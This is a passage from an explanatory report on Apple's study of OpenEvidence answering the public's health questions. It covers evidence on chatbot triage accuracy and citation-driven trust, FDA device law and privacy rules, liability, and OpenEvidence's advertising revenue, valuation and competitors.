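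Free-text advice can be hard for the reader to follow, though. One of the smaller models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested sometimes gave conditional advice: go to the emergency room if your blood pressure is above 180/120, to a clinic the same day if it is between 140 and 180, and otherwise within two weeks. Doctors might find that sensible, but a person without a blood pressure monitor still doesn't know whether to go.

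More recent models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers patients' questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 8 per cent of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. These cases differ from those given to ChatGPT Health, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the models have improved. Again, no patient typed the questions.

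### Few readers check the citations

Supporters of evidence-grounded answers often say that citations let people check what they read, but this requires people to follow the links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how many people do so in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. About 300 participants each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in every reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations.

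Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them, or just under 10 per cent. That figure overstates how much checking they did, because the researchers counted anyone who hovered over a citation to see the web address, even if they didn't open the page or compare it with the reply.

Participants could ask about anything, including the distance to the moon. Someone asking about a new lump has more reason to check the answer, so people may check health answers more often than these participants did, although medical sources are also harder to read.

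To check a source, a reader must also judge how strong its evidence is, not just confirm that it contains the claim. OpenEvidence introduced letter grades that show the strength of the evidence. If physicians need that help, lay readers need it even more.

### Citations raise trust in wrong answers too

Harvard professor Brownstein wants people to trust answers appropriately. Trust is appropriate when it rises and falls with the quality of the answer, and citations do a poor job of producing that kind of trust.

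Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read replies from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches, including one on how often adults need vaccines, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy they seemed. Adding reference links raised trust equally whether the links were valid or led nowhere, and the effect was larger among people with less education.

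Ding and colleagues reached a similar result with one qualification. In some replies they replaced the proper citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted these replies less than those with proper citations, but more than those with none. Some evidently noticed that a web address had nothing to do with their question. A wrong medical citation would rarely be so obvious, because it would normally come from a real journal and concern the right disease.

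Citations can still do more good than harm overall. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers are right, and readers act on 60 per cent of answers without citations and 80 per cent of answers with them, whether or not the answer is right. Citations then raise the number of right answers people act on from 54 to 72, and the number of wrong ones from 6 to 8. Most readers benefit, but only because the system is usually right, and one in ten of the answers they act on is still wrong. If the system were right only half the time, the same citations would do as much harm as good.

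Li and Aral used coloured highlighting to show the system's confidence in each statement, and this lowered trust whether the stated confidence was high or low. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has a reason to display links and leave out confidence labels, although readers need both.

Participants in Apple's study may already trust AI on health questions. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that a majority of the British public trusts LLMs at least somewhat on health, and that regular use predicted trust better than anything else the survey measured. People who volunteer for a study of health AI are probably regular users. The survey can't show that regular use increases trust, since people who already trust these tools will use them more. Either way, trust ratings in Apple's study are likely to be high even if the answers are mediocre.

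### Plain language solves part of the problem

OpenEvidence's answers are very hard to read. Lilly and Monga (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy, Readability, and Consistency of Artificial Intelligence Models*, asked OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and Gemini what three joint diseases are, how doctors treat them and what the outlook is. They repeated the questions daily for a week in August 2025 and scored the 189 replies by the US school grade needed to read them. The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient material at grades six to eight, which an average 11- to 14-year-old can read. ChatGPT and Gemini averaged about grade 12, while every OpenEvidence reply scored grade 17 or above, which is beyond the level of a bachelor's degree.

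The replies were dense paragraphs full of technical terms and citations, though not especially long. Rheumatologists generally rated them the most accurate of the three, especially for rheumatoid arthritis. So the study app has good material to start from, but needs to lower its reading level by about nine grades. That is probably feasible, since Lilly and Monga cite earlier work in which LLMs rewrote patient leaflets at a much lower grade level and kept the important clinical information.

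A low reading grade doesn't guarantee that people understand an answer, because these scores mostly reflect the length of words and sentences. "Stop if your eGFR drops" would score as easy reading, though few patients know that eGFR is a measure of how well the kidneys work. Understanding a health answer also includes knowing what to do next, and the Oxford participants often didn't know that after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

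Plain language may even make a bad answer more dangerous. *ChatGPT models provide higher‐quality but lower‐readability responses than Google Gemini*, a comparison of answers about unstable shoulders, warns that patients may confidently rely on Gemini's lower-quality answers because they are easier to read. The researchers did not test this on patients, but it is plausible. In the headache example, the mistaken advice to take a painkiller and lie down is easier to follow than a paragraph on drug classes.

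The answers still need to be written in plainer language than grade 17. *CARE-Bench* cites an older national estimate that 36 per cent of American adults have basic or lower health literacy, and they would not understand text at that level. Plain language would help most when the user has given the right facts and only needs an explanation, such as what a diagnosis means or why the doctor chose one drug over another. For a new symptom, the app would help more by asking questions about it before answering.

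### When patient and doctor use the same tool

Apple quotes Robert Wachter's complaint that companies build and test AI for patients and AI for clinicians "in separate worlds". He expects a shared tool to bring better-prepared patients, better conversations and smoother next steps.

There is a good case for patients and doctors using the same source. A doctor whose patient brings in advice from an unfamiliar chatbot may spend half the appointment working out where it came from. If both used the same source, the doctor could open the same papers and explain why a trial does or doesn't apply to this patient. A mistake that doctors report could also lead to a correction in the public version. And a patient who has read the same guideline as the doctor is better able to ask why the doctor wants to depart from it.

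The evidence for these benefits doesn't exist yet. UCSF's planned CareConnect trial comes closest to testing Wachter's claim, but it is very small.

The main objection is that patients rely on their doctor to catch the app's mistakes, and a doctor who consults the same source is less likely to catch them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the app gives 50 of every 1,000 patients a wrong answer, and doctors using their own judgement and other sources catch 40 of these errors and miss 10. If half of the doctors instead looked the question up in the same tool and accepted the same wrong answer, they would miss all 25 errors among their patients. The other doctors would miss five, for a total of 30.

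Many participants in Apple's study probably have a doctor who also uses OpenEvidence at least sometimes, even if the company's figures for daily use are too high.

Doctors also accept wrong answers from LLMs too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each judged 16 skin cases with the help of an LLM that cited its sources, without being told that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers. The study left out questions with more than five cited passages to limit how much the physicians had to read. OpenEvidence's answers typically have far more citations, so checking them would take considerably longer.

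Whether the objection holds depends on what caused the error. If the software's collection lacks an important trial, or the software ranks it too low, the doctor's search will probably miss it too, and the matching answers will look like confirmation. But a doctor can catch an error caused by a fact the patient left out. A doctor who sees the patient with the headache will ask when it started, learn that it came on in under a minute, and put a different question to the tool or, more likely, not need it. The Oxford trial suggests that lay people often leave out facts when they ask, so a doctor with the same tool would still be a good check on many mistakes, provided the patient gets to the doctor in time.

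Doctors can protect that check by taking the patient's history before reading the app's answer. If they read "migraine" first, they may ask only the questions that fit a migraine. When a decision carries serious risk, they can also consult a source that doesn't depend on OpenEvidence's search, such as a hospital pharmacist or a specialist colleague.

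## What changes in law when the reader is a patient

Congress also counted on doctors to check a computer's advice when it decided which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate. The FDA oversees medical devices, and software can count as one, even without any hardware, if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. Makers of riskier devices have to show the FDA evidence before selling them.

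In December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from that definition. One of them is part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives information or recommendations to help decide on a patient's care. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, or section 360j(o)(1)(E) of Title 21 in the U.S. Code. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

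1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient details, peer-reviewed studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

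The FDA explains its interpretation in non-binding guidance. Critics of the 2022 version argued that the agency had added requirements Congress never wrote, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and is more permissive.

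### When a doctor asks

OpenEvidence's service for doctors meets the first two conditions fairly easily. A typed question contains no image or signal, even if it quotes a test result. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as ordinary medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The service's answers draw on studies and guidelines, which the statute lists as examples of medical information.

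Most of the users are health care professionals under the FDA's definition, which covers people whom a state or other authority has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Nurses and pharmacists therefore count, but medical students, whom OpenEvidence also admits, generally don't.

The software may list or rank options but may not replace the professional's judgement. An answer that compares three second-line diabetes drugs is legally safer for OpenEvidence than one that tells the doctor which to prescribe. But since January, the FDA has said it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

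Citations matter most for the requirement that the professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA recommends much more than links, including a plain description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, the test results, and a note of any missing patient information. In one of its examples, software that ranks depression treatments fails the requirement partly because users can't get the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. Some of OpenEvidence's links probably lead to articles that a doctor without a subscription can't read, and the company keeps much of its method secret. Developers may satisfy the requirement in other ways, so neither problem necessarily means OpenEvidence fails it.

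The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the evidence, and that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Software intended for such decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption from medical device regulation, however good its citations are.

OpenEvidence probably qualifies when doctors use it as a reference, but this is an inference because no FDA ruling on the service is known. The handouts it drafts for patients probably also qualify if a doctor reads them first, because the FDA's examples include software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers.

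### When a patient asks

If a lay user gets the same answer with the same citations, the exemption no longer applies, because the software is not advising a health professional. The FDA writes that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Better citations or plainer language can't restore the exemption. The FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, which doesn't qualify partly because its user is the patient.

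A company can still offer health software to the public without FDA review. The FDA says its digital health policies continue to apply to software for patients, and some of them are lenient.

The simplest option is to provide general information. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said companies could do this without regulation unless they claimed something was "medical grade", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. In MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, Makary gives ChatGPT and Google as examples of products that provide information, and says the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. The trade publication MedTech Dive also reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. But television remarks don't bind the agency,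 and Makary is no longer in charge. An August FDA press release names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

Congress separately excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided it has nothing to do with disease. The FDA's general wellness policy also covers some low-risk products that are devices, as Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* explains. The FDA uses enforcement discretion for those products, meaning it chooses not to apply the device rules. It can reverse that choice, which doesn't mean it has tested the product. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want to stay within the policy to avoid features that imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management. Dexcom, for example, added generative AI to an over-the-counter glucose sensor in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations,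 and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

A company can also ask the FDA to clear its product as a device. UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it calls the first software device with patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods. The clearance is narrower than that suggests. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* reports that the tool is available only on prescription, collects information through conversation, and follows a physician's insulin instructions. This may be why a government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. An app that takes almost any health question would be much harder to test than UpDoc's tool.

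### Where the study app might fall

Apple's announcement doesn't mention the FDA, and there is no known FDA ruling on the study app. Apple's disclaimer that the app is "not meant to diagnose or treat any condition" helps its case, but the FDA can look at other evidence of what a company intends.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make that argument about ChatGPT Health, which has a similar disclaimer, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They point out that the FDA can consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask for a diagnosis and doesn't build in safeguards to stop them, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

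The argument is weaker against Apple because its app has guardrails, though Apple hasn't shown how well they work. Another weakness is that the argument may also apply to search engines, which people use to look up their symptoms and which the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. But Apple's study will record in detail what participants ask. If many describe symptoms and ask what is wrong, Apple will find it harder to say it didn't expect this use.

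Personal measurements make the app look more like a medical device. The statute excludes software that displays laboratory results with general background information from the definition of a device, but not software that interprets them. The wellness policy may help with heart rate, because it can cover products that measure bodily functions, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). An app that explains a rising heart rate as a possible sign of illness would be harder to defend as a wellness product.

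The law also applies to each function of a product separately, which is awkward for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions in the same window. The classifications below are inferences from the statute and the FDA's guidance.

| Question to the app | Likely status of the answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What is a resting heart rate? | Not a device function | It gives general information |
| How can I get fitter and lower mine? | Healthy-lifestyle exclusion or wellness policy | It concerns fitness, not a disease |
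| What does my potassium result mean for me? | Possibly a device function | It interprets a laboratory result |
| Mine has risen from 62 to 90. Is it my thyroid? | Probably a device function if the app suggests a diagnosis | The purpose is diagnosis |

Being part of a research study doesn't exempt the app from device law. If the app is a device, Apple could study it without clearance under the rules for investigational devices, which generally require consent and ethics review. Lower-risk studies don't need an application to the FDA, but the agency can halt a study that puts participants at unreasonable risk. Apple hasn't said whether it relies on these rules. Any product Apple later bases on the findings would need its own legal basis.

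The FDA is still working out its approach, and in August 2026 it asked for public comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the proposed framework assesses risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Functions for patients may need tighter controls because lay users are less able to recognise errors, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

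The FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the most important question for Apple. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes this omission and says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA has more than 500 comments to consider, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that they offer competing advice.

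### Privacy outside the doctor's office

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It normally applies when a hospital doctor enters a patient's details into OpenEvidence, but usually not when the patient types the same details into a consumer app. Even a laboratory result that HIPAA protected at the hospital generally loses that protection once the patient sends it to such an app.

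Among other companies' health assistants, HIPAA coverage tends to depend on whether the service connects users with clinicians. Athni reports that Amazon and Verily, which do, market their assistants as HIPAA-compliant. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT Health that way, and HIPAA doesn't fully cover Anthropic's consumer product. Apple hasn't described any clinician treating participants through the study app, so HIPAA probably doesn't cover the data Apple collects there.

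The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify it and their users after a breach. Under its Health Breach Notification Rule, breaches include hacks and sharing data without the user's authorisation. The rule covers personal health records that can draw information from several sources and that exist mainly for the individual. The study app combines participants' questions with HealthKit data, so it might qualify, but Apple could argue that it keeps its records mainly for research. The rule mostly helps people after a breach and does little to limit what an app collects. The FTC can also act against companies that break their privacy promises, which gives some legal force to Apple's promises about study data.

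Participants' most direct protection is probably the consent form. Federal rules require informed consent and ethics review for most federally funded research and for clinical studies of FDA-regulated products. If Apple pays for the study itself and the app isn't a medical device, those rules may not apply, and Apple would be asking for consent and an ethics review under its own policy. Whether the app is a medical device could therefore also affect participants' rights as research subjects.

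### Who is responsible for a harmful answer

If a doctor follows a wrong answer from OpenEvidence and a patient is harmed, the patient would normally sue the doctor or the hospital for malpractice. The doctor made the decision, and the exemption for doctors' software assumes that the doctor could check the basis for the answer. But suppose a participant in Apple's study has a bleed around the brain and stays at home because the app suggests treating a migraine. No doctor has made a mistake, so the participant would have to sue Apple, OpenEvidence or both.

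It is unclear whether such a claim would succeed. To prove negligence, the participant would have to show that the companies owed a duty of care and breached it, perhaps because the app never asked how suddenly the headache began. Under product liability law, a court would first have to decide whether the answer is a product or just information. US courts have often protected publishers of wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. An app that writes a personal answer from someone's measurements is less like a book, so Apple and OpenEvidence can't count on the same protection.

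The disclaimer would help Apple and OpenEvidence defend themselves, but less if the answer told the participant it was safe to wait. Their contract, which they haven't published, would partly determine how they divided any damages. If the app is a device, the FDA would probably look to Apple first. Covington notes that the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, even when another company supplies the underlying model.

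Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in shifting this responsibility to developers, but their argument is even stronger for software used by the public, who have no means of testing it. The proposal would not help people harmed by an app that isn't legally a medical device.

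A doctor can also become responsible later. If a participant brings the app's summary to an appointment and the doctor accepts its explanation for a rising heart rate without investigating, the participant may have an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor.

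## How OpenEvidence earns money, and what Apple adds

OpenEvidence is free for doctors. Drug and medical device companies fund it by paying to advertise to them, and investors value the company at billions of dollars. Members of the public are worth much less to these advertisers, and neither Apple nor OpenEvidence has said who would pay to answer their health questions once the study ends.

### Why a drug company pays to reach a doctor

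Drug companies may advertise prescription drugs to the American public, but only a clinician can prescribe them. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that advertisers pay OpenEvidence $70 to $150 or more per thousand ad views. The average for Facebook and Instagram is $5 to $15.

The higher price can be a bargain for a drug company. Suppose a drug brings its maker $10,000 a year per patient. At $150 per thousand, 20,000 views cost $3,000. If they lead one doctor to start one extra patient on the drug, the company takes in more than three times what it spent in the first year. The same 20,000 views on Facebook would cost $300 at most, but few viewers would have the disease and hardly any could write a prescription.

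Timing adds to the value, because a doctor who asks which drug to choose may be about to prescribe one. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, an OpenEvidence investor, says in MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) that drug companies can reach doctors as they search and get "more precise targeting than other channels."

The NPI check also helps sell advertising, because advertisers can be confident that the person seeing the ad is a clinician. A service open to everyone would have to separate doctors from other users or lose some of its value to advertisers.

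### Where the ads appear

Nadler told MedCity News that the software needs a few seconds to find and collect evidence, and that the ad fills this wait. The ad disappears when the answer is ready. He says doctors don't find it intrusive, because they would have to wait anyway. The default model now answers in about five seconds, so the ad is brief, and it gets shorter as the software gets faster.

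Other accounts leave room for more advertising than Nadler described. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search* describes ads that appear "alongside relevant content". The version of OpenEvidence's advertising policy cited here, last updated in August 2024, permits banners, videos, links to sponsored areas and native advertisements, which are made to resemble the material around them. The company can change the policy at any time. Nadler may have been describing the usual practice in early 2026, while the policy covers everything the company permits.

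OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between ads and answers. It says the two systems are fully unconnected, that it clearly marks ads, and that advertisers can never influence an answer. The policy mentions no outside audit, so doctors have to take the company's word for this. No public evidence shows that an advertiser has ever changed an answer, and the company would be foolish to allow it, since doctors would leave if they found out.

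The promise covers advertisers' influence on answers, but it is less clear how a doctor's questions affect the ads. According to MedCity News, the company's privacy policy lets it record which topics a clinician engages with and tailor ads to that person's specialty and interests. The advertising policy also allows contextual advertising, which normally means matching an ad to what is on the screen. If OpenEvidence matches ads to the current question, the ad system must receive some information about that question, and "fully unconnected" is too strong a description.

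An ad can also affect treatment without changing the answer. A doctor asking about the patient with diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure might see an ad for one drug for five seconds, then read an accurate answer that lists this drug and two others as reasonable choices. Some doctors will then pick the advertised drug over one they would otherwise have chosen, which is what the drug company paid for, even though the answer is unbiased and its citations are sound.

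Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine*, a summary of a *JAMA* article, accepts that ads give clinicians access to AI tools when their institutions don't subscribe to a paid service. It calls for clear labels, oversight by health systems and professional bodies, and strict limits on targeting ads by specific queries. The limits on targeting would cost OpenEvidence the most, because matching ads to questions is a large part of what it sells.

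### What the revenue reports add up to

OpenEvidence is a private company and doesn't publish accounts. Most of the available revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Revenue at an annual rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $50 million | Sacra |
| November 2025 | $150 million | Sacra's estimate |
| Around the turn of the year | About $150 million, from ads | The Information, in EMARKETER |
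| February 2026 | Over $100 million | MedCity News |
| July 2026 | About $300 million | One unnamed source, quoted by The Information |

The first two figures come from Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*. The last appears in PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026), which cites a report by the technology news outlet The Information. The Information's source took part in discussions about new funding, and people in that position often want the company to look good.

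If the figures are roughly right, revenue tripled in the five months to November 2025, growing about 25 per cent a month. It then doubled in around seven months, growing about 10 per cent a month, which is still very fast for any business.

The figures are harder to reconcile with Sacra's ad prices. Revenue of $150 million a year is $12.5 million a month. OpenEvidence reported about 18 million consultations in December 2025, so each brought in roughly 70 cents. At $70 to $150 per thousand views, one ad view earns 7 to 15 cents. Each consultation would need five to ten ad views, but Nadler describes a single ad during a short wait. Advertisers may pay well above Sacra's range, doctors may see several ads per consultation, or part of the money may come from elsewhere. The revenue estimate could also be too high.

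Robinson puts the US market for digital drug advertising at $20 to $25 billion a year. OpenEvidence's reported $300 million would be between 1 and 2 per cent of that. This leaves a lot of room to grow, although the total presumably includes ads aimed at patients, which OpenEvidence can't attract with an audience of doctors.

The same unnamed source told The Information that the company was breaking even on cash while it invested in training its models. Few AI companies growing at this rate break even. But breaking even also means the company had little spare cash in July to subsidise a large free service for the public.

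### Income other than ads

Sacra lists two further sources of income: premium features for health systems, and licences that let other companies build OpenEvidence's technology into their own software. The licences are more relevant to Apple. OpenEvidence has separate terms for services that businesses and developers can buy or use, so it already has a legal framework for supplying another company's product. How much it earns from licences is unknown.

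Sacra also expected OpenEvidence to move from free access towards charging hospitals for each user. OpenEvidence's rival UpToDate charges hospitals about $500 per user, by Sacra's estimate, while OpenEvidence earns $124 per user from ads. So far the company has kept its hospital service free, which suggests that it still values doctors' attention above subscriptions. If hospitals object to drug ads inside their record systems, OpenEvidence would earn nothing from questions asked there.

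OpenEvidence also has a prescribing partnership with Tandem, a company later known as Forus. If OpenEvidence were ever paid according to which drugs doctors prescribe, it would have a far more direct interest in their choices than it does with ads, and a promise to keep ads away from answers would not cover that interest.

### From $3.5 billion to $15 billion

| Date | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|
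| July 2025 | $3.5 billion | Completed round |
| About a month later | $6 billion | Offers under consideration, later the company's valuation |
| January 2026 | $12 billion | Completed round of $250 million |
| July 2026 | $20 billion | Round of $200 million considered, but unlikely |
| Reported by October 2026 | $15 billion | Recently reached, according to Stenlund |

Sacra puts OpenEvidence's 2025 valuation at $3.5 billion. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup Considers $6 Billion-Valuation Investment*, reported investment offers at nearly double that valuation, citing three people involved. By January the valuation had doubled again, to $12 billion, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* (2026). The investment firms Thrive Capital and DST Global led that round, and OpenEvidence said it had raised nearly $700 million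 in total.

A valuation is the price per share in a deal multiplied by the total number of shares, so a fairly small investment can produce a very large valuation. In January, investors paid $250 million for about 2 per cent of the company.

Investors were also paying mostly for growth. At $12 billion, OpenEvidence was worth about 80 times its annualised revenue. At $15 billion and with revenue of $300 million, the multiple falls to 50 or below, so investors have become somewhat more cautious even though the valuation has risen. If they eventually value the company at ten times revenue, which is still generous, it would need revenue of $1.5 billion a year to justify the latest price. That is 6 to 7.5 per cent of the digital drug advertising market as Robinson measures it. Investors might reasonably want a second business by then, and a service for the public is an obvious candidate.

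According to PYMNTS, OpenEvidence was unlikely to raise $200 million at a $20 billion valuation, partly because new shares would dilute the holdings of founders and shareholders. But $200 million is only 1 per cent of the company at that price, so dilution can hardly have been the deciding reason. The same source said that in the months before July, OpenEvidence had held talks with a large technology company about being acquired, which might have been.

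Computing costs could push the company towards a sale or another funding round. Cooley, the law firm that advised on the January deal, says in *OpenEvidence Raises $250 Million Series D* (2026) that the money will go into research and computing, because OpenEvidence has several AI agents work on an answer. The number of questions has more than doubled since December 2025, and each one uses computing capacity whether or not anyone clicks on an ad. A large technology company could supply that capacity from its own data centres.

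### What Apple adds during the study

In its announcement, Apple doesn't mention payment or say whether OpenEvidence may supply Apple's competitors or whether the study app carries ads. No other public account of the terms has appeared. Ads are very unlikely, since they would interfere with a study of what makes people trust an answer. Apple may be paying a fee, or OpenEvidence may be supplying the technology free in return for publicity and a chance at a larger contract.

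The study adds few users. Even if Apple fills all 200,000 places, the study will have less than a quarter as many participants as OpenEvidence has verified clinicians. If each participant asks three questions a week, which is a lot for someone in reasonable health, the total will be 600,000 a week, about 6 per cent of what OpenEvidence handled in its busiest reported month. To match OpenAI's 300 million a week, each participant would have to ask more than 200 questions a day.

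OpenEvidence also learns less from these questions than from doctors' questions. Nadler told MedCity News that "every question represents a gap in clinical knowledge and understanding", and that seeing how doctors reason helps the company improve its software's reasoning. Apple has ruled out training AI models on study data, and OpenEvidence reportedly deletes its copies within a day. Apple will keep the ratings and surveys, which contain most of the information about what the public wants from such a service. Unless their contract says otherwise, Apple could use this information to replace OpenEvidence.

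OpenEvidence gets Apple's endorsement. It had marketed itself to doctors, and can now tell hospitals, journals and investors that Apple chose it for a study of the public. That could be worth more than a fee, particularly since OpenEvidence has discussed both a sale and a new funding round in the same year.

### What it would mean to be part of the iPhone

The numbers would be very different if Apple built the service into its Health app or Siri. Apple hasn't said whether it will, according to Technopolis News, which reports that the company wants to see how people use the answers before it decides "what, if anything, to ship."

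Suppose 100 million Americans had a suitable iPhone and one in ten asked a health question each week. That would be ten million questions a week, slightly more than OpenEvidence now gets from clinicians. If half of the 100 million asked three questions a week, the total would be 150 million, or half of OpenAI's. The study can't show which estimate is closer, because people who install a research app to ask about their health will ask more often than iPhone owners in general.

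Being built in also matters because Apple could show people the answers by default. The public already takes health questions to ChatGPT and Google, and OpenEvidence would have to persuade people to switch to a separate app.

Apple could, however, present the service entirely as its own, without OpenEvidence's name. OpenEvidence would then earn the income and pay for the computing but gain no public following. It would also depend heavily on one customer, which could renegotiate the price or change suppliers when the contract ended.

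### Why advertising to doctors does not carry over to patients

OpenEvidence could not pay to answer those ten million weekly questions with the ads it sells now. At Facebook's average prices, one ad per question would bring in $50,000 to $150,000 a week, or $2.6 to $7.8 million a year. That is less than 3 per cent of OpenEvidence's reported revenue, even though its clinicians ask about as many questions. Ads aimed at people with a particular disease would cost more than the average Facebook ad, but patients can't prescribe the drug, so a sale would depend on the patient asking for it and the doctor agreeing.

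Targeting is also far more intrusive for lay users than for doctors. An advertiser who sees a dermatologist's question about psoriasis can infer that the doctor treats skin disease, which is already public. If a lay user asks the same question, the advertiser can infer that this person or someone close to them has psoriasis. Most users would be horrified to see an ad based on their question about HIV, a miscarriage or suicidal thoughts, and the FTC could investigate if the company had promised to keep such information private.

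Apple's App Store rules make this even harder, because they forbid apps to use data from HealthKit or health research for advertising. An app could still show ads that don't use this data, but the data is what would make the ads valuable.

The answer and the ad also can't be kept apart in the same way when the reader isn't a doctor. A doctor recognises an ad for a new heart failure drug as marketing and knows the alternatives, but someone just diagnosed with heart failure may take it as part of the advice, even if it is labelled. Showing an ad while the answer loads is harmless when a doctor is looking up a dose, but not when someone with chest pain is asking whether to call an ambulance.

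That leaves three other ways to pay for a public service. Apple could pay OpenEvidence and treat health answers as a reason to buy an iPhone, users could subscribe, or insurers and hospitals could pay in the hope of fewer unnecessary visits. The first option is the simplest, because Apple already makes its money from devices and subscriptions and doesn't need to earn money from each question.

### What the rivals offer

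OpenAI has moved into both of OpenEvidence's markets. It offers ChatGPT Health to the public and, PYMNTS reports, has offered ChatGPT for Clinicians since April. When it launched, ChatGPT Health could use a person's medical records and Apple Health data with their permission. ChatGPT for Clinicians helps with documentation and medical research and cites the literature, much as OpenEvidence does. OpenAI has other income, so unlike OpenEvidence it could run such a service for years without drug ads.

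In January 2026, Anthropic began letting paying US subscribers connect their health records to Claude. In *Health Takes Center Stage, Open Evidence Acquired (Predictions 2026, #5 and #4)*, Battelle (2026) expected Google to follow OpenAI quickly, and Google already answers health questions above its search results. Amazon and Verily also connect users with clinicians, which the other companies and Apple's study do not do. These clinicians can examine a patient or write a prescription when the software can't help further.

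OpenEvidence's closest rival among doctors is still Doximity, which also grew by signing them up directly and offers its AI tools for free. The two companies have settled their lawsuits but continue to compete for the same doctors and advertisers. Robinson argues that OpenEvidence has an advantage because doctors use it to make decisions about patients, so they open it more often and see more ads.

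OpenEvidence has two clear advantages over the general AI companies. The first is its licences to the full text of leading journals. Sacra calls these licences exclusive, but if they aren't, or when they expire, OpenAI can afford to buy the same content. The second is that several hundred thousand clinicians use OpenEvidence habitually, which is harder for a competitor to replicate. Their use of it gives their patients a reason to trust its answers that OpenAI can't easily match with ChatGPT.

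A third advantage, which applies only to Apple, is that it can work with OpenEvidence without strengthening a competitor, at least while OpenEvidence remains independent. OpenEvidence makes no phone, watch or general assistant. Google competes with Apple in all of these, and OpenAI bought a hardware company in 2025.

OpenEvidence has no clear advantage in the quality of its answers to the public. Nobody has published a comparison of the study app with ChatGPT Health or Claude, and physicians disagree about whether OpenEvidence is better than general models even on doctors' questions. Its rivals also have far more experience with how ordinary people phrase their questions, which is where many conversations in the Oxford trial went wrong.

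### What could come after the study

Apple plans to run the study for more than a year, so full results can't arrive before late 2027. Either company could change its plans well before then.

A licence is the most natural next step if Apple decides to offer health answers. OpenEvidence already has terms for business customers, and the two companies will have a working system. Apple also agreed in January 2026 to base its own models on Google's Gemini, which shows that it will use other companies' AI. The obstacles are mostly outside their control. At least one publisher's agreement mentions only physicians, so OpenEvidence may have to pay journals again to serve the public. Apple would also have to settle which answers the FDA regards as the work of a medical device, which it can leave open more easily in a study than in a feature on every new iPhone.

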